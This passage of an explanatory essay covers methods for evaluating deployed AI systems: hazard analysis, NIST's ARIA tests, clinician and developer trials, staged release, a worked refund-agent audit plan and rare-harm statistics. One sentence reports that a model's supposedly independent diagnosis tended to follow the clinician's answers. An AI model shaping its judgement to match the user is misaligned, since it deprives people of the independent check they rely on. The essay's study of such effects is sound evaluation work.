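The control diagram depends on the hospital's rules as well as the software. Doctors are in control if they may ignore an alert, but if the hospital requires them to act on every alert, the software in effect controls them, even with the same code. PHASE tells analysts to consider both arrangements. It also adds a loss scenario that is uncommon in older machinery, in which a developer updates the model, or staff find new uses for it, and the existing safeguards no longer fit. Companies that run agents face this whenever they switch to a newer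 model.

Even if an audit of the sepsis model alone found acceptable accuracy and fairness, a baby could still die because a doctor misread an alert or trusted it too much. The analysis lists such hazards but doesn't measure how often they occur. The list also depends on who draws it up, so Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts work separately and compare results. The work is slow. For another of their cases, an automated insulin pump, the lead researcher met the developers monthly for eight months. None of the three cases involved an AI agent, and the researchers didn't test whether teams that use PHASE cause less harm.

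### Scripted prompts, attackers and ordinary users

The next step is to run the system. NIST, the US measurement laboratory, does this through its ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) programme. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three kinds of test. Model tests check an application's claimed abilities, red-teaming stress-tests it, and field tests examine how people use it in ordinary life. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications planned trips, planned meals around dietary restrictions, or discussed TV series without giving away the plot.

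NIST (2025) published example scores for one application in each scenario. The maximum is 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application won't meet the needs of its intended use. Each column describes a different application and task, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Test | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
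| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field test | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The TV guide looked riskier with ordinary users than in the model test, while the meal planner looked much less risky. The test's scripted prompts may explain part of this difference. The meal planner's eight prompts were all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one asked for the food "the more raw, the better". Few people planning a real dinner would ask for that. A company that relied on the model test alone could have worried too much about the meal planner and too little about the TV guide.

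These scores are only a demonstration. They have no margins of error, which NIST still plans to develop, and only the field test scores include users' opinions. In 111 of 741 uncalibrated judgements, the assessors who read the conversations couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rule. The field tests ended with a questionnaire that asked how likely people were to cook the recommended meal. Nobody checked whether a person with an allergy then ate something dangerous, so ARIA's field tests measure the interaction between people and software but not the outcome.

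Researchers can go further with agents by giving one a complete task in the real world. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that had to publish an iPhone app. Besides writing the code, it had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass Apple's review. The app is now available in the App Store, so the agent handled steps that coding benchmarks leave out.

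A single success doesn't show how often an agent would fail, and it is hard to interpret if people helped. The researchers therefore recommend recording every human intervention, so that readers can tell whether the agent finished alone and, if not, how often people stepped in. They also recommend practising the test beforehand, watching the agent as it works, releasing the logs and reporting the cost.

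### Trials with and without AI

To learn whether a system helps, an evaluator can randomly assign people to work with or without it. Testing the AI alone as well shows how much of its ability reaches the final decision. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave written cases to 50 physicians. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

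A company that tested only the model would have expected a large improvement. The trial didn't establish why physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions, but neither explanation has been tested. The true effect was also uncertain and could have been anything from a loss of four percentage points to a gain of eight.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) changed how physicians worked with the model. In a trial of 70 clinicians, a customised version of GPT-4 produced its own diagnosis, compared it with the clinician's, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 percent if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent if they saw it second, compared with 75 percent using ordinary reference sources. The AI alone scored 87 percent in the main results, although the abstract gives 90. The redesigned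 collaboration came much closer to the model's own performance, which suggests that the way people used the model had limited their performance in the earlier trial.

The comparison between the two trials is loose, because different clinicians took part and the 75 percent came from the first answers of people who later saw the AI's opinion. Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the AI's opinion, which was supposed to be independent, followed the clinician's when it was given the clinician's answers. If so, the model behaved differently in the system than it did alone, and a component test cannot detect that difference.

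The size of the benefit also varies with the task and how the advice is presented. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial of 92 physicians in which GPT-4 raised scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a radiology experiment in which the format of the advice had a large effect, and neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses was clearly better than no advice. All of these studies used written cases or images, so they did not measure effects on patients' health. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so the studies are now more useful as examples of how to design an evaluation than as estimates of the benefit.

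*CentaurEval* (2025) uses a similar design for programming, with four conditions: people alone, people with an AI, the AI alone, and the AI with protection against procedural failures, such as a command that doesn't run. The last condition separates agents that can't solve the problem, which need a better model, from agents that have a solution but can't carry it out, which may only need better tools.

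Trials can also show that users are wrong about whether AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards the developers estimated that AI had made them 20 percent faster. Researchers relying only on a survey would have wrongly concluded that AI sped up the work. Because the developers described each task before the coin toss, the researchers also avoided the common error of counting lines of code or completed items. AI can raise those numbers by writing longer code or splitting the same work into more pieces.

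The slowdown is out of date. METR (2026), which ran that trial, began another in August 2025 with 57 developers. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for those who had taken part before and 4 percent for new recruits, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial lost many of the cases where AI helped most. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

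A company that tests a customer-service agent can avoid much of this problem by assigning customers at random before they know which service they will get. Some customers assigned to the agent will still demand to speak to a person. The evaluator should count them in the agent's group, because otherwise an agent that drove away everyone it served badly could look good.

### Staged release and incident reports

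A trial usually ends before rare faults appear, so companies often release a new system in stages. Suppose an online retailer receives 100,000 refund requests a week and is introducing an AI agent to handle them. The agent has a fault that harms one customer in 2,000. If it handles all the requests at once, it harms about 50 people in the first week. If it handles 1 percent of requests in the first week and 10 percent in the second, it harms five or six people over the two weeks.

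Staged release limits the damage but can give false reassurance. The fault has a 61 percent chance of harming nobody in the first week. That chance falls below 1 percent in the second week, but the retailer still has to notice the harm. Some problems also depend on scale. Swindlers may not bother to study an agent that handles one request in a hundred, and a review team that copes with ten cases a day may stop reading carefully when it gets a thousand.

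After release, reports from customers and staff can reveal kinds of harm that no one had listed. But the company can't tell from them whether the system is getting safer unless it also counts how often the system is used. If the retailer receives 20 reports from 100,000 requests one month and 30 from 300,000 a few months later, reports have risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 20 to 10 per 100,000 requests. The rate could have fallen because the agent improved or because customers gave up reporting. To find out which, the retailer has to look for harm directly rather than rely on reports.

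### An evaluation plan for a refund agent

The retailer's evaluators should first list the losses they want to prevent. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) describes five categories of harm that can help them find the less obvious ones. A customer suffers an allocative harm if they are owed money and don't get it, and a quality-of-service harm if they have to explain the problem three times because the agent handles imperfect English badly. The agent could also cause a representational harm by treating people from a certain neighbourhood as likely cheats, or an interpersonal harm by revealing a woman's new address to an abusive former partner. If many retailers use the same agent, the same customers may lose money at all of them, which is a societal harm.

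| Loss | How the retailer can measure it | Who would report it unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Customer wrongly refused | Recheck a random sample of refusals | Some of the customers |
| Customer gives up before a decision | Contact a random sample of people who left the conversation | Almost nobody |
| Retailer pays a false claim | Recheck a random sample of payments | Nobody, since the recipient benefits |
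| Refund arrives late | Time from first message to payment | Some of the customers |
| Agent reveals private information | Search the logs for disclosures without an identity check | Seldom the victim, who may never find out |

The retailer has to measure false payments as well as wrongful refusals. Otherwise an agent that approves everything could get a perfect score.

Complaints are a poor measure of harm because some people are much less likely to complain than others. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 700 of every 100,000 requests from fluent English speakers and 1,400 of every 100,000 from other customers. If fluent speakers complain about 30 percent of these refusals and the other customers about 10 percent, the retailer receives 210 complaints per 100,000 requests from fluent speakers and 140 per 100,000 from the others, who appear to be better served even though the agent wrongly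 refuses them twice as often.

A random sample avoids this bias but may contain too few people from small groups. If 5 percent of refusals concern customers who write in Spanish, a sample of 1,000 refusals includes about 50 of them. At a 9 percent error rate, only four or five of those refusals would be wrongful, too few for a reliable comparison with other groups. The evaluators should therefore examine extra cases from small groups, then weight the results to match the real mix of customers.

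The comparison condition is the service customers had before, in which staff handled the requests. The evaluators also want to know which part of the new system to change, so they vary three parts separately:

- **Model:** the current one or a newer one.
- **Permissions:** the agent can read only the retailer's order records, or it can read the courier's delivery records too.
- **Approval rule:** the agent's refusals take effect at once, or a member of staff checks each one first.

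This makes eight versions of the agent. With the group that staff serve, there are nine groups, and each receives 100,000 requests over nine weeks. The software assigns customers to groups at random and keeps them in the same group if they make another request. The table shows invented results for wrongful refusals per 100,000 requests. Staff working without the agent wrongly refused 500.

| Version of the agent | Refusals take effect at once | Staff check each refusal |
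|---|---|---|
| Current model, order records only | 900 | 750 |
| New model, order records only | 750 | 675 |
| Current model, delivery records too | 360 | 210 |
| New model, delivery records too | 210 | 135 |

In this example, 600 of the original 900 wrongful refusals happen because a parcel was lost and the order records say only that the retailer sent it. In the other 300, the agent misunderstands the customer or the refund policy. The new model halves these misunderstandings, but wrongful refusals fall by only a sixth and the agent still does worse than staff. Access to delivery records cuts wrongful refusals by 60 percent with no change of model. Staff who check the refusals catch half of those caused by misunderstandings, but none of those caused by lost parcels, because they see the same records as the agent.

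The experiment tests for the limiting component in three places at once and shows how the parts affect one another. The new model reduces wrongful refusals by 17 percent when the agent lacks delivery records, but by 42 percent when it has them. An evaluator who tested the model upgrade first, without the delivery records, might have wrongly concluded that better models hardly matter.

Each change may cause other losses, so the plan measures several outcomes. The agent could reveal addresses from delivery records, and checking refusals delays honest answers as well as mistaken ones. If all the groups shared one team of reviewers, extra checks for one group would slow refunds for the others, so each group with staff checks needs its own reviewers.

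A log doesn't show how many refusals were wrongful, because it records only what the agent decided. Suppose the agent refuses about 10,000 requests in each group, and auditors examine 1,000 refusals per group without knowing which version made them. For nine groups, at ten minutes a case, this takes 1,500 hours. The audit would estimate that delivery records prevent between 445 and 635 wrongful refusals per 100,000 requests on average, and that the new model prevents between about 18 and 207. A much smaller audit might miss the new model's effect. The auditors also need to examine a sample of payments, which takes more time.

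### How many trials a rare harm needs

Wrongful refusals are common enough to count, but an agent might reveal a victim's address only once in many thousands of requests. If this happens with probability *p* in each request, and requests are independent, the chance that it never happens in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The evaluator can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any value of *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5 percent. The limit is where

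*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 requests without a disclosure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. To show that it is below one in 100,000, the retailer needs about 300,000 requests without a single disclosure. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000.

A safe system can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is one disclosure in 200,000 requests, half the permitted level, it has only a 22 percent chance of making no disclosures in 300,000 requests. Comparing two versions takes even more data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from two disclosures per 100,000 requests to one, the retailer would need about 2.4 million requests for each version, or almost a year of all its business.

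Running the same test many times doesn't solve the problem, because the runs aren't independent. If an agent passes 26 airline benchmark tasks five times each, the formula suggests a failure rate below 2.3 percent, based on 130 successes. But if the agent always gets the same result on the same task, the repeat runs add no information, and the limit based on 26 successes is about 11 percent. The test cases also have to be right. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the key, so an agent that failed those tasks might have been correct.

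When a harm is this rare, preventing it is often easier than measuring it. The retailer can block the agent's software from displaying any address, so that an address is disclosed only if the agent tries to reveal it and the block fails. It can then count the attempts that the block stops. These near misses are more frequent than actual disclosures, so the retailer can tell much sooner whether a new model has made things worse. It can't work out the rate of actual disclosures from this count, because the block may fail in exactly the cases where the agent makes unusual mistakes.

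### Whether safety is a property of the model

Some harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, are unacceptable even once. Developers can't wait to measure how often they happen, so they test models for dangerous abilities before release. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) doubt that such tests can establish safety. They argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model.

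Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may mention only a deadline and a document. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email never sees. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be where the attack arrives, such as email filters and lists of dangerous websites.

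Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. It mainly concerns misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They accept that a model should refuse to produce some content, such as child abuse images, whatever the context. They also want testing to continue, but as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would prefer outsiders to do this testing, since a developer has little reason to look for dangers it can't fix.

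Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its use, so a blanket rule in either direction is unhelpful. The case for model-level measures is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't monitor users, suspend their accounts or limit what the model may do on their computers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) therefore studies a safeguard inside the model itself, removing dangerous material from the training data.

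Tests of a model's abilities also affect how companies protect the whole system. The same paper notes that Anthropic activated stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent. Both companies acted on what their models might be able to do, without needing evidence that anyone had used them for harm.

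Two trials with beginners in biology show how much a model's ability on a test can differ from its usefulness in practice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 to over 17 percent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) studied beginners in a physical laboratory. The models helped with some of the work, but participants who used them more did not do better, and the researchers conclude that benchmarks may overstate how useful the models are to untrained people. The laboratory study used models from mid-2025, so today's may help more.

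Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such test scores don't measure the risk to the public. But it takes 300,000 safe uses to rule out a rate of one in 100,000, so an evaluator can't learn about catastrophes by watching deployments. For catastrophes, a test that may overstate the danger is better than one that can't detect it until the harm occurs. For the refund agent, measuring harms directly is better, because they are likely to be frequent and modest and the retailer can observe them.

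### Who holds the data, and what the rules require

The model's developer and the retailer that uses it each see only part of what happens. The developer may have records of the agent's actions for thousands of businesses, so it can notice a problem that many of them share, but it usually can't see whether a customer got the money. The retailer knows about the payment and any complaint, but not whether the same agent has failed elsewhere. A customer who has lost out at several shops may be the only person who knows about all of those losses.

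Raman and colleagues propose duties that follow this division. Companies that supply models should disclose whom they supply and study how their design choices affect fairness later, or give outside researchers enough information to do so. Companies that deploy the models should disclose information about their users and evaluate the effects on them. Raman and colleagues want lighter duties for small firms, which could not carry out a 1,500-hour audit. They also warn that disclosure can expose sensitive information and doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

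That last problem is serious for agents because their logs may contain addresses, bank details and private messages. The advice to release logs suits an experiment with an iPhone app, but a retailer can't publish its customers' conversations. It can instead let a few auditors read a random sample with names removed, delete the copies afterwards, and publish the counts along with the number of requests. Outsiders would have to trust the retailer's auditors unless an independent body could inspect some of the same cases.

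There is little settled guidance on how to evaluate a whole deployment of AI agents. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with practitioners on monitoring AI systems after release. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), quotes their repeated calls for guidance on methods. The center also runs an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its three priorities are industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for US government contractors. The law firm Pillsbury expects the work to extend to permissions and testing methods, and thinks it may eventually influence what buyers require of their suppliers.

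The EU's AI Act places legal duties on both providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. A retailer that substantially modifies a general-purpose model may have both sets of duties. The act calls for continuing oversight and monitoring, but Raman and colleagues observe that its criteria for high-risk systems emphasise health and safety. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also prioritises serious incidents and malfunctions. An agent may wrongly refuse thousands of people $30 each without causing any event that qualifies as serious under either set of rules, so it will probably be up to the retailer whether anyone counts those refusals.
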